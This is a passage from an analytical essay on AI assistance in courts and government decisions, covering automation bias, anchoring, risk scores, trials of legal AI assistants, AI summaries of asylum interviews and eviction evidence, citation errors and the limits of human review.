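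| List the payments that each side reports | Task | Software, with a clerk checking the ledger and the tenant's papers | Treat any payment missing from the ledger as disputed |
| Calculate the arrears with and without disputed payments | Task | Software | Show both totals, with no result marked |
| Decide whether the tenant paid the £600 | Reserved decision | The judge who hears the tenant and the agent | No order until the judge has recorded a finding |
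| Compare the final total with £1,800 | Task | Software, with the judge checking | Return the case to the judge if any input has changed |
| Choose the date for leaving | Reserved decision | The same judge | No suggested date on the form |

Under this invented law, the decision point belongs at the finding about the cash, where the judge can still reach a different result. The eviction order doesn't need a separate reserved decision, because she has no choice about it once she has settled the facts. She still signs the order and is responsible for it, but if the signature were the only decision point, the court would be asking for her judgment after the result was fixed.

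## How assistance comes to determine outcomes

Under the finished list, the judge who hears the tenant decides the question of her £600. Suppose the judge's screen also shows a note, generated from the transcript, that the tenant's account of the payment is "inconsistent". The judge may weigh the testimony and reject the note, or she may let the note decide the question for her. Either way, the court's record will show a finding by the named judge at the right decision point. Experiments on whether people follow software have had mixed results, although critics of AI in courts often assume that judges will. Much seems to depend on how easily people can check what they see and how much time they have.

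### An assistant for default judgments

When a defendant never answers a claim, a court can give the claimant a *default judgment* without a trial. Only 6% of defendants in Los Angeles debt collection cases respond, so court staff are usually the only people who might notice a defect in the claim. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant designed to help staff check these claims. It runs on GPT-4.1 and marks each legal requirement "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with quotations linked to the pages they come from.

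The team trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, then randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 real cases, with up to ten minutes for each. The assistant raised average accuracy per requirement by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time per requirement by about a quarter, from roughly 49 seconds to 37. One requirement was that the claimant must not ask for more money than the original complaint did. Unaided students caught 11 of 18 breaches of this rule, and assisted students caught 17.

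Averaged over the seven requirements, unaided students were right about 88% of the time, the assistant alone about 93% and assisted students about 94%. A student who copied every recommendation would have scored almost as well as one who checked them all, so these gains don't show that the students were thinking for themselves. The cases where the assistant was wrong are better evidence of that. Assisted students caught most of its errors but accepted some that unaided students had avoided, which is automation bias on a small scale. The good advice they accepted more than offset these mistakes.

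A reader could find the answers to all seven requirements in the filings, so most of this work consisted of tasks. Worledge and colleagues suggest a similar assistant for undefended eviction cases, where staff must compare leases with rent ledgers. It might well help with the arithmetic in the tenant's case. But the students never received a recommendation about who was telling the truth, and no quotation could have settled that question.

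### Who follows wrong advice

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice, and the cadets did not seem any readier than the public to accept it.

That experiment covers only errors of *commission*, in which someone follows a wrong suggestion. The judge in the builder's case made an error of *omission*, because nothing on her screen showed that an email was missing. A low rate of following bad advice is weak evidence that people notice what a tool leaves out.

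Expertise also seems to reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers who are paid by the task, and gave them unfamiliar questions such as whether a criminal would reoffend. In studies where experts did work from their own jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. The studies are few and differ in design, so the tally can't give a rate for judges, but it is a good reason not to assume that judges will behave like the online workers.

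### What judges did with risk scores

The longest record of judges working with software comes from risk scores in American criminal courts. These are older and much simpler than language models. Most combine a few facts, such as age and criminal record, into an estimate of whether someone will reoffend or miss a hearing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the research and conclude that the scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

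The strongest study in the review is a randomised trial in Wisconsin by Imai and colleagues, with 1,891 cases. Judges received a score and a recommendation in some cases but not in others. They followed the recommendation 70% of the time, but they would have agreed with many of the recommendations without seeing them. Comparing the two sets of cases is more useful, and the judges' error rates did not differ significantly between them. The scores may still have influenced decisions, since a tool can improve some and worsen others. A later analysis of the trial found that the tool made more mistakes than the judges did and was unnecessarily harsh in recommending cash bail, and that judges who ignored it were often right.

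In Virginia, a tool introduced in 2003 recommended alternatives to prison for people with low scores. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges often departed from its recommendations and that its influence declined over time, whereas growing dependence on the tool would have increased its influence. In their simulation, following every recommendation led to fewer and shorter prison sentences and slightly more reoffending. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) describes a separate analysis of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions, in which the recommendations made low-risk offenders significantly more likely to avoid jail. The two findings are compatible because a recommendation can change the outcome for some defendants even if judges reject it for many others.

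Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no evidence of over-reliance here. Their reading seems fair for risk scores but may not apply to language models. A judge who receives a risk score still has to decide on a sentence and explain it, whereas a language model can supply both for the judge to sign.

Resisting software is not in itself a sign of good judgment either. Angelova and colleagues studied 62 bail judges and found that only some did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. Those judges considered useful details that the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although an address was a poor predictor of misconduct. In Virginia, judges were harsher towards Black defendants when they departed from the tool.

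### How a rejected suggestion can still count

Anchoring can affect even people who disagree with the software. Suppose the eviction form suggests giving the tenant 14 days to leave, and the judge thinks that is too short and gives her 21. The court would count this as an override, but if the judge would have chosen 42 days on a blank form, the suggestion has still left the tenant with three weeks less.

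The best-known demonstration with lawyers comes from Englich and colleagues in 2006. They had legal professionals throw a pair of dice before proposing a sentence for a shoplifter. The dice were loaded to total three or nine, and everyone could see that the number had nothing to do with the crime. People who threw a three proposed about five months on average, and people who threw a nine proposed about eight. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) adapts this experiment to test an AI model.

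Spamann, whose war crimes experiment Posner and Saran repeated with GPT-4o, similarly found with colleagues that an arbitrary sentencing figure influenced judges and students at least as much as precedent did. In real courtrooms, though, judges hear several figures. In a preregistered experiment with 475 German law students, sentence recommendations from the prosecution and the defence both had an effect, and their order made no difference. A figure from software might therefore have less influence where the parties propose their own. But the parties can contest each other's figures in open court, while they may never learn of a figure that software shows the judge.

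These experiments used numbers, so it is less clear how strongly a page of legal argument anchors its reader. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, argue that any single answer can anchor a reader, even a bad one. They blame the chat window in particular, because it shows one answer without showing how much a second might differ. They also suspect that judges will turn to chatbots mostly in hard cases, where judges are least sure and the tool is most likely to fail. This is plausible, but they offer no experiment to support it.

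Nielsen and colleagues cite research by Liu and Li in a court in Shenzhen, China, where judges first decided on an outcome and then asked a language model to justify it. The model's arguments can't have anchored a decision already made, which is part of the case for having people judge first. Liu and Li still saw a danger, because judges easily overlook errors in an argument that supports their own conclusion.

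### When agreement takes one click

The UK Home Office's IPIC tool (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases) recommends to officials which immigration cases to pursue. Privacy International, a campaign group, obtained training manuals for the tool through freedom of information requests, and *The Guardian* reported on them in November 2024. Officials had to tick boxes and write an explanation to reject a recommendation, but could accept one without explanation by clicking a button and confirming that other records were up to date.

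The Home Office describes IPIC as a rules-based system, not AI, and says that a person remains responsible for each decision. The distinction between rules and AI matters little here, because rejecting a recommendation takes the same extra work either way. Suppose an official handles 100 cases a day, and rejecting a recommendation takes three minutes longer than accepting it. If she rejects 20, she loses an hour. Even if she doesn't trust the tool, she may accept recommendations she doubts to finish on time.

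The Home Office could reasonably say that it needs officials to explain why they reject a tool's advice. Designers can't correct the tool without knowing the reasons, and some rejections may reflect an official's own prejudice. But the same reasoning applies to acceptances, since wrong recommendations do damage when officials accept them. The manuals show that rejecting a recommendation took more effort than accepting one, but not how many decisions this changed.

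The best experimental evidence comes from outside law. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled material with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, and those who viewed AI favourably also corrected fewer errors. An immigration official has more reason than these participants to care about the answer, but is also under more pressure to get through cases quickly.

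Defaults can favour one side even when the system makes no recommendation. In the Los Angeles trial, the website marked any requirement that a student had not reached after ten minutes as "satisfied". This was harmless in an exercise, but in a working court it would produce a finding for the debt collector only because time had run out.

### Cover for the person who follows

A bail judge who releases a defendant takes a personal risk. If the defendant then attacks someone, newspapers are likely to name the judge, but they are unlikely to write about the harmless people she keeps in jail. A recommendation to release reduces that risk, because she can point out that she followed it.

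In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, the economist Alex Albright reports signs of this effect among bail judges in Kentucky. The judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not in others, so she could separate the effect of a recommendation from that of the risk score behind it. Recommendations to be lenient made judges considerably more lenient in borderline cases. Because the score already contained the information about risk, Albright argues that the recommendation made a visible mistake less damaging to the judge's reputation. The pattern fits this explanation, although nobody can observe the judges' motives directly.

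This kind of cover isn't always harmful. If fear of headlines had been keeping low-risk people in jail, a recommendation that relieved the fear may have brought judges closer to the decisions they already thought were right. In the benefits agency, the same mechanism would push the official toward refusing claims. If she wrongly refuses a claim on the tool's recommendation, she has still followed the process, but if she pays it against the recommendation and it turns out to be fraudulent, she has to explain herself. The agency made her the reviewer so that someone would answer for each refusal, yet the easiest way for her to avoid blame is to agree with the tool.

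This probably matters more in some places than in others. Virginia's judges could also have used their tool's recommendations to shield themselves from blame, but they often chose not to.

### Vigilance and skill

People find it hard to keep looking for something that rarely appears. If a tool makes one serious error in every 200 files and a clerk reviews 20 files a day, she will encounter an error about once every two weeks. As the tool improves, she will go longer between errors and have less reason to expect one in any given file.

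*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports on a survey of 380 law students in India. Those who had come across invented citations said they checked AI output more often. The students who check most are also the most likely to find invented citations, so the survey can't show which came first. People may start checking only after a bad experience, in which case they would check a more reliable tool less.

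The most relevant experiment on skill is a randomised trial by four law professors at the University of Minnesota with about 100 upper-level students. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes its design. One group used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a memo combining five legal sources, and the other wrote it unaided. Everyone then answered six multiple-choice questions without notes or AI. Next, they applied the law to a client's problem, again without AI, but they could consult their own first memo. Finally, both groups spent 20 minutes revising that second piece of work with Gemini.

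The professors had predicted that early use of AI would weaken students' understanding, but it did not. The AI group wrote better first memos, by 50% to 70% according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, and also did better on the later problem without AI. The professors think the tool gave students a stronger foundation. That may be right, but those students also had better memos to consult during the later problem, so some of their advantage could have come from the memos rather than their reasoning.

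When participants revised their drafts with Gemini, weak drafts tended to improve, but strong drafts sometimes got worse. A lawyer who lets a model polish good work may be replacing her own thinking with something more average. However, when essays are graded twice, some of the best scores fall and some of the worst rise by chance. Nobody in the trial revised without AI, so it is hard to say how much of the decline Gemini caused.

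AI tools also improved students' work on four of six tasks in another experiment, which Michigan Law (2025) describes. Each student did two tasks unaided, two with OpenAI's o1-preview and two with Vincent, a legal research tool.

The Minnesota tasks took less than three hours in total, too short for anyone to lose a skill. IDM's *Law Firms Risk 'Cognitive Surrender' to AI* describes a consultancy's claim that dependence on machines is already impairing lawyers' judgment, especially among juniors. The claim rests on interviews with 16 senior people at commercial firms. They may be right about their juniors, but interviews can't measure a decline in judgment. The long-term risk is therefore mostly inferred from how people learn. A judge who no longer works through contested evidence will presumably get worse at it and become less able to catch the software's mistakes.

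### More output than anyone can check

The Los Angeles court shows that the hurried approval Vos predicted can happen without AI. Its staff receive as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment in debt cases each year. Worledge and colleagues estimate that staff attorneys spend about four minutes on each request, or roughly four seconds a page for an average file of 55 pages. The team examined a random sample of 92 requests, all of which the court had granted, and found that six had defects that should have prevented any judgment, such as a debt that was too old to claim.

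In effect, the debt collector's paperwork served as the recommendation, and the court approved it. This supports Vos's view of the effects of pressure, but it makes a ban on assistance less attractive, because the court was already letting bad claims through without an assistant. It might do better with one if it used the time saved for checking. At 37 seconds for each of seven requirements, the assisted students needed a little over four minutes a case, about what the court's staff spend now. Experienced staff would probably be quicker. But if the court responded by cutting the time to two minutes, its staff would no longer be working under the conditions in which the students caught most of the assistant's errors. Debt collectors can also use AI to file more claims, which would use up the time saved.

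The largest trial with working judges took place in Pakistan. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. The first received JudgeGPT, a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and linked to Pakistani case law, and training in how to use it. The second received the chatbot and a general course on law and technology. The third received only the general course. In a district where a typical share of judges had both the chatbot and the training in how to use it, courts resolved about 1,848 more cases a year, a rise of 6.3%. Appeals per case did not increase.

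That estimate looks high. These judges typically made up about 20% of their district's judges, so if their colleagues' output stayed the same, each would have had to resolve nearly a third more cases. Yet judges with the targeted training logged in only about three times every two weeks. Judges were assigned at random, but the estimate for cases compares districts before and after, with only one year of data afterwards. The chatbot may well have helped, but probably by less than estimated.

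The chat logs are better evidence of who decides. Nearly 60% of prompts asked for information about law or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently settled the conclusion and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, the judge delegated a substantial task, such as assessing the right decision or writing an order with little input. These are shares of prompts, not of cases, and a judge can ask for an assessment and then ignore it. Still, this last group casts some doubt on the paper's conclusion that judges did not use the tool as an autonomous decision-maker. More encouragingly, the targeted training seems to have moved judges towards using the tool for work whose outcome they had already chosen.

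The steady appeal rate is only mildly reassuring, because people appeal when they can afford to and think they will win, and a litigant who doesn't know that a chatbot assessed her case can't complain about it. Mehmood and colleagues could not yet examine how often higher courts reverse these judgments, and reversals may take years to emerge.

### Whether open delegation would be safer

Some legal scholars conclude that mixing human and machine work on the same question can be worse than openly handing the question to the machine. They argue that people wrongly expect software to reason as they do, and so miss its mistakes, especially in work that people do badly. The reviewer's attention and skill then decline until she approves whatever she receives. The machine is then making the decisions, but everyone affected believes that a person is. Because the person's presence reassures them, the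 institution can adopt a tool that would never have passed the tests required for use without a human reviewer.

The evidence goes against the middle step of this argument as a general rule. Bail and sentencing judges often overrode their tools. Law students working with the Los Angeles assistant caught most of its errors, and were slightly more accurate than the assistant on six of the seven requirements, though that advantage was not statistically significant. They could check its recommendations because they could open the page behind each one. The argument remains stronger where there is no such page, as with the tenant's credibility.

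Even when people don't defer completely to a tool, a court might be lax about the tool's accuracy merely because it expects them to catch the errors, though they may catch only some. Openly delegating decisions to a tool doesn't guarantee strict tests either. The British law on benefit decisions made by computer, for example, doesn't require a low error rate. Most courts couldn't openly delegate a ruling anyway.

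The scholars advise dividing the work into separate pieces, giving some to software and some to people, and considering a ban on AI where the pieces can't be separated. The list for the eviction case divides the work this way. A ban may do more harm than good where the alternative is a clerk who has four seconds for each page.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do the checking the policies expect of them, so the policies legitimise flawed tools. An agency can adopt a doubtful system, point to the official who reviews its output as a safeguard, and blame that official when the system fails. Green would require the agency to justify the tool in writing before adopting it, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both for public review and approval.

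One reply is that people have done better in some recent experiments than Green's argument implies. Another is that oversight rules give claimants something to enforce. Without a legal test of meaningful involvement, nobody could challenge the benefits official's two-minute reviews on that ground. A third is that written justifications can also become a formality, as impact assessments sometimes do. None of these replies defeats Green's main point that a reviewer's presence shouldn't count in a tool's favour until someone has tested whether she can do the job.

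The Los Angeles trial is close to the kind of evidence Green has in mind, and Worledge and colleagues present it as a reason to run a more realistic test with court staff. The students had training, a checklist and ten minutes a case, so a court that cited their results to justify four-minute reviews would be using human oversight in the way Green describes.

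## Research and summaries

The law students in the Los Angeles trial could check each of the assistant's recommendations by opening the page it was based on. That doesn't work for a fact the software has left out, because nothing on the screen leads to it. A judge can check every line of a summary or research memo, find no errors, and still decide the case based on the software's choice of what to include.

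### One witness statement, two summaries

Suppose the tenant who says she paid £600 in cash gives the court this statement:

1. I lost shifts in February and fell behind with my rent.
2. On 14 March I took £600 in cash to the letting agent's office and gave it to Mr Cole. I asked for a receipt. He said the printer was broken and he would post one. It never came.
3. My sister drove me there. She saw me go in with an envelope, but she stayed in the car.
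4. On 2 April I texted Mr Cole, "Did you post that receipt?" He didn't answer.
5. In my first letter to the court I said I paid at the start of March. That was a mistake. My bank statement shows that I withdrew £600 on the morning of 14 March.

A descriptive summary might read as follows, with paragraph numbers in brackets:

> The tenant states that she gave Mr Cole £600 in cash at the letting agent's office on 14 March, and that he said he would post a receipt but none came (2). She states that her sister saw her go in with an envelope but stayed in the car (3). She states that she texted him about the receipt on 2 April and got no answer (4). She states that she was mistaken when she first told the court she had paid at the start of March, and that her bank statement shows a £600 withdrawal on 14 March (5).

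A clerk could check this against the statement without deciding whether to believe the tenant. The same tool, with different instructions, might instead produce six sentences, four of which make findings:

| Sentence in the second summary | Does it make a finding? |
|---|---|
| The tenant fell behind after losing shifts. | No |
| She claims to have paid £600 in cash but has no receipt. | No, though "claims" hints at doubt |
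| Nobody saw her hand over the money. | Yes, on the facts. She mentions only that her sister stayed in the car, and other people may have been in the office |
| Her account of the date is inconsistent. | Yes, on credibility. She gave two dates and explained the change |
| The issue is whether she can document the payment. | Yes, on the law. The court may be free to accept her word |
| Without proof, the arrears stand at £2,250. | Yes, on the outcome. At that figure the court must evict her |

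A careful judge could cross out the four findings and still have a misleading summary, because the two remaining sentences are accurate but omit the text message and the bank withdrawal. The withdrawal doesn't prove that Mr Cole received the money, since the tenant could have spent it elsewhere. But anyone deciding whether to believe her would want to know about it.

### From the upload to the first search result

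The second summary doesn't require a bad tool or a biased clerk, because small choices at several steps can produce it.

The first choice is what to upload. The landlord's ledger and tenancy agreement arrive as files, while the tenant emails photographs of her bank statement and text message a week later. If the clerk uploads only what is already in the case management system, the software receives the landlord's documents and the tenant's account without her evidence.

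A prompt can assume a disputed fact. "Summarise the tenant's explanation for her arrears" assumes that she is in arrears. A prompt that avoids this assumption is "list everything each side says about the £600". *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a Korean test of 13 language models on judicial work, includes prompts that push the model towards a wrong answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the test, scored 0.830 out of 1 on these items, compared with 0.933 on items that tested whether it would accept invented content. Weaker models did worse on both.

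A word limit forces the tool to leave things out, and how it frames the issue affects which facts seem worth keeping. If the issue is whether the tenant can document the payment, her missing receipt is central and her sister hardly matters, but both matter if the issue is whether she paid.

Legal research also involves choosing the order of the results. Suppose an appeal court ruled in 2009 that a tenant without a receipt had failed to prove a cash payment, and ruled in 2021 that a judge may accept a tenant's word alone. A search for "cash payment no receipt" might rank the 2009 case first because its wording is closer to the query and more judgments cite it. If the 2021 case comes thirtieth, a memo based on the first five results will wrongly advise that tenants need documents, even though all its citations are real.

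By the time the tenant gives evidence, software has given the judge an issue, a rule and a view of the tenant's credibility. Under the list of reserved decisions, the judge still makes the finding about the £600, but she may see little left to decide.

Courts may underestimate this risk because research sounds preparatory. *Generative AI in legal* (Runyon, 2025) describes a framework from the National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute that rates research tools as moderate risk and decision-support tools as high risk. Under the framework, a tool's risk can also change with its use. On that reasoning, the second summary is decision support, whatever the supplier calls the product. Judge Bowon Kwon of South Korea's IP High Court, whom Runyon quotes, would rule out AI that assesses a person's credibility, and the sentence about the inconsistent date is such an assessment.

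### How often summaries fail

The most useful evidence from live use comes from British asylum cases. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, has a tool that summarises asylum interviews, whose transcripts can exceed 50 pages. In a 2024 pilot, specialists read every summary before caseworkers saw it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). All asylum caseworkers received the tool, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, in April 2026. Specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July, and 22% failed, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*.

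The two checks seem to have used different standards, so the tool may not have got worse. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the ministry's rule that a summary fails if it isn't useful for orientation or scores 2 or below for consistency. Specialists also score whether the summary leaves out the most important facts, but a low score for this can't fail it by itself. The 22% may therefore exclude summaries whose only fault is an omission.

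Open Rights Group, the campaign group that investigated the tool, objects that 203 summaries are only about 0.3% of the estimated 70,000 cases in that period. If the sample was random, it was still large enough to show that the true failure rate was probably between 17% and 28%. The small share matters more to the claimants than to this estimate, because specialists checked almost none of the summaries in the other cases.

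The pilot found no difference in the quality of decisions made with and without the tool. But the specialists had already removed the bad summaries, so the pilot didn't test how caseworkers respond to them.

It did find that caseworkers reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster, a saving of 32%. Ministers describe the tool as only an aid, as in the answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), and say that caseworkers still read every document. Illingworth argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead of the transcript. That is slightly overstated, because some users said the summary refreshed their memory of a case, which could make a full rereading quicker. Still, someone who rereads 50 pages after reading a summary may well skim the parts it doesn't mention.

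*TriBench-Ko* tests for omissions separately from other errors. It gave models a Korean court decision or other case material with a prepared statement, such as a summary, and asked whether the statement was correct. GPT-5.4, which did well on invented content, scored only 0.533 on statements that tested for omissions, where random guessing would score at most about 0.5. In one case, the Supreme Court had held a mortgage contract void because a party lacked the capacity to make decisions. Qwen3.5-9B, a small Chinese model, accepted a summary that gave the right conclusion but left out the evidence of incapacity and the court's response to the lower-court judges.

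The models in this test judged summaries that people had written, so the scores don't show how often models leave things out of their own summaries. The scores are more relevant to the popular idea of having a second model check the first. The test also took its omission questions from 36 source items and allowed only very short answers, so newer models with time to reason might do better.

Medical researchers have studied omissions more closely than lawyers have. In *OmitEHR* (Lin and Welch, 2026), two doctors reviewed AI summaries of 25 hospital admissions. Using a tool that flagged possible omissions, they confirmed an average of 5.6 clinically meaningful ones per summary. The count includes omissions that only one doctor considered meaningful, and hospital records differ from case files, so the figure can't be applied to courts. But it suggests that omissions are common even when nobody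 is arguing a side.

The medical work also suggests ways to catch omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that models asked to find what was missing from a clinical note did poorly, however the question was worded. They did much better when the software first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tests whether a summary includes a particular fact by changing that fact in the source and measuring whether the summary becomes a less likely summary of that source. If it doesn't, the summary probably never contained the fact. Someone still has to choose which fact to test. Lin and Welch avoid that by training their tool on summaries written by doctors, but a court that did the same with old judgments would copy the tendency of the judges who wrote them to overlook certain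 things.

### Invented authorities and missing ones

The tests of legal research tools that Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, publicised in 2024 are now out of date. In July 2025, Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, tested ChatGPT and three legal research tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) on 200 US legal questions for a newer study, *VLAIR*. Lawyers answered the same questions without generative AI. The AI products averaged 78% to 81% for accuracy. Their overall scores, which also counted the quality of their sources, were 74% to 78%, against 69% for the lawyers. Scores averaged 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction.

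These results are encouraging for research tools, with some reservations. The questions indicated which jurisdiction to search, suppliers could withdraw before publication, and at least one supplier was a customer of Vals AI. Westlaw and Lexis weren't tested.

A tool with a high average can still produce several kinds of bad citation, and they need different checks:

| Fault | What finds it |
|---|---|
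| The case doesn't exist | Looking it up |
| The case exists but doesn't support the point | Reading the passage |
| A later case or statute has changed the law | Checking the case's later history |
| The most important case is missing | A fresh search that doesn't start from the memo |

The first fault gets most of the attention. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI errors, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 of the 2,203, someone cited a real authority for a proposition it didn't support. The paper also mentions a federal case from October 2026 in which the person who wrote the filings admitted that some propositions came from Westlaw's AI tool and that nobody had checked them.

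Software can help check citations, but it produces many false alarms. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in 1,300 short excerpts from legal documents. OpenAI's GPT-5, working as an agent that could look things up, found 84.4% of them. Its F1 score, which also penalises false alarms, was 55.0%, so more than half of its warnings were probably wrong. It took about 15 steps per excerpt and struggled with subtle errors.

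Tools that search a legal database before answering tend to cite real documents that are out of date or incomplete, according to *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026). *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) therefore argues for a stricter test, in which an authority counts only if it supports the proposition for that jurisdiction, date, court and stage of the case. The 2009 ruling on receipts would fail this test even though it would pass a citation check.

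Even the stricter test covers only the authorities in the memo. Demir tested how models respond when the right authority is missing. The models read passages from US court opinions and chose which of five holdings (rulings on a point of law) each passage cited. In 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case. The models could answer "none of these", but Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash picked a wrong holding in 38% of those passages and OpenAI's older GPT-4o-mini in 86%. The other four generative models fell in between. Most of the six were cheaper models running with little reasoning, so the best research products may make this error less often.

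Caution can also lead a model to reject correct answers. Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, picked a wrong holding in 30% of the altered passages, but it also rejected the right holding in 26% of the others. Such caution is often worthwhile for a court, because an unnecessary rejection takes somebody a few minutes of searching, while a wrong authority may decide the case. But a model that correctly answers "none of these" still hasn't found the missing case. In *TriBench-Ko*, noticing missing precedents was the hardest task, with an average score of 0.293.

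### Safeguards and their limits

A court can restrict a tool to *closed sources*, such as the case file or a vetted database. This reduces fabrication but doesn't prevent other mistakes. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a test in which experienced public defenders put 100 queries to NotebookLM, Google's tool for questioning a chosen set of documents. It had a small set of relevant briefs, yet 66% of its answers had problems, though some of those answers were only long-winded, not wrong. Closed databases can also be slow to update. In the Vals AI study, ChatGPT's sources beat those of the legal tools only on questions that needed the latest information.

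A related rule bars outside facts that the parties haven't addressed. Suppose a tool with web access finds a notice that the agent's office was closed in mid-March. If the summary included it, the tenant could lose her home because of a web page that she had never seen and that might be about a different branch. Turning off web access doesn't fully solve this, because models also learn facts in training. In the Vals AI study, when ChatGPT couldn't find a judgment or statute, it would say so and then answer from its training data. The judge can use an outside fact fairly only by putting it to both sides first.

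Links to the source passage make each sentence quick to check. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a prototype for sworn pre-trial testimony that extracts facts from the transcript with page and line numbers, and also lists those that are partly or wholly missing from the summary. In one example, it flags a "$10 million life insurance policy" because the witness gave the amount but never mentioned life insurance. Farzi and colleagues haven't tested whether lawyers make better decisions with the prototype, and a fact it fails to extract won't appear on the list. It is still a better design than the Home Office's pilot tool, whose designers left out transcript references to keep it simple.

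Using the same neutral prompt for both sides prevents a clerk from asking for one party's "explanation" and the other's "evidence". The court should write the prompt before anyone opens the file and keep a copy. The Home Office refused to disclose its prompts, so claimants can't tell what the tool looks for. But identical words can still favour one side. For example, "List the documents that support each party" suits a landlord with a ledger better than a tenant who paid in cash.

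The most promising safeguard is to show the parties the summary and let them correct it, because they know what it should contain. According to the law firm Dechert, the American Arbitration Association's AI process invites the parties to comment on the summary, and the arbitrator reads their comments before directing the software to write a legal analysis. Asylum claimants, by contrast, may correct the record of their interview but never see the summary, and nobody specifically tells them that AI was involved. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* cites a legal opinion the group commissioned, according to which denying people the chance to correct inaccurate summaries may breach data protection law.

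Correction works best for people with lawyers. A tenant without one may not realise that the missing bank withdrawal matters, or may take an official-looking summary as settled. Each side will also try to use corrections to strengthen its case, so a court should accept corrections that point to a passage in the file and leave new arguments for the hearing.

None of the published studies can show how the product a court buys will handle that court's files. Runyon reports advice that courts build their own tests, because suppliers may tune their products to known tests. One cheap test would use closed cases in which the judgment names the decisive document, and count how often the tool's summary includes that document. The test would not detect when the tool leaves out a document that the original judge also overlooked.

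### Whether description is possible at all

Open Rights Group argues that summarising asylum cases "necessarily requires omission, simplification, and selection", and the same is true of the first summary of the tenant's statement. It left out her lost shifts, which can't affect the eviction under this invented law, but leaving them out still required a judgement about what is relevant. It also left out the broken printer. If the agent's office printed other receipts that afternoon, either Mr Cole lied to the tenant or she made up his excuse, so a detail most people would cut might settle who is telling the truth.

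The objection is correct that the line in Quebec's guidelines between descriptive and normative selection is partly a matter of degree, but part of the difference is one of kind. "She gave two dates" reports a witness's evidence, while "her account is inconsistent" judges it, and a court can ban the second kind of sentence in a summary of any length.

The judge can make the remaining choice, what to include, in advance, as with the list of payments. If she asks for everything the tenant says about the payment or the receipt, the first summary breaks her rule because it omits the printer. Anyone can show this without deciding whether the tenant paid.

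Defenders of AI summaries can reply that clerks also choose what to include, and that under *Morgan* subordinates could sift the evidence for the Secretary of Agriculture. The studies above don't compare AI summaries with clerks' summaries, so they can't show that software is worse. But a judge can ask a clerk why something was left out. Different clerks also tend to overlook different things, whereas a court that uses one tool for every eviction case may miss the same kind of fact in all of them.

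The length of the source also matters. The first summary cut about 120 words to about 100, which was hardly worth doing because the judge could read the statement in under a minute. Cutting 300 pages to one saves hours but discards nearly everything. A court could reasonably use such a summary to navigate a file, provided the judge reads in full the documents relevant to each reserved decision. Each party could name the few documents it relies on, which would have brought the builder's email to the judge's attention if the homeowner had known to ask for it.

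## Drafting the reasons for a decision

A judge has to explain in writing why one side wins, and software can now write that explanation in seconds. Setting out the history of the proceedings is a task, while choosing the grounds is a decision. Much of the writing falls between the two, because a judge who has decided that she doesn't believe a tenant, for example, usually hasn't yet worked out how to explain why.

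Suppose the judge in the eviction case tells a tool, "The tenant loses. I don't believe she paid the £600. Write it up." The tool returns a page containing the sentence "The tenant's account lacked the consistency the court would expect of a genuine payment." The judge had disbelieved the tenant because she had no receipt, but the judge reads the page, finds it convincing and signs it. The court then evicts the tenant for a reason nobody had in mind when the judge made the decision, and lawyers disagree about whether that matters.

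### When an opinion won't write

American judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write". A judge who has settled on a result tries to justify it, finds that she can't do so honestly, and changes the result. On this view, writing the reasons is the last stage of deciding, so a judge who hands over the writing skips part of making the decision.

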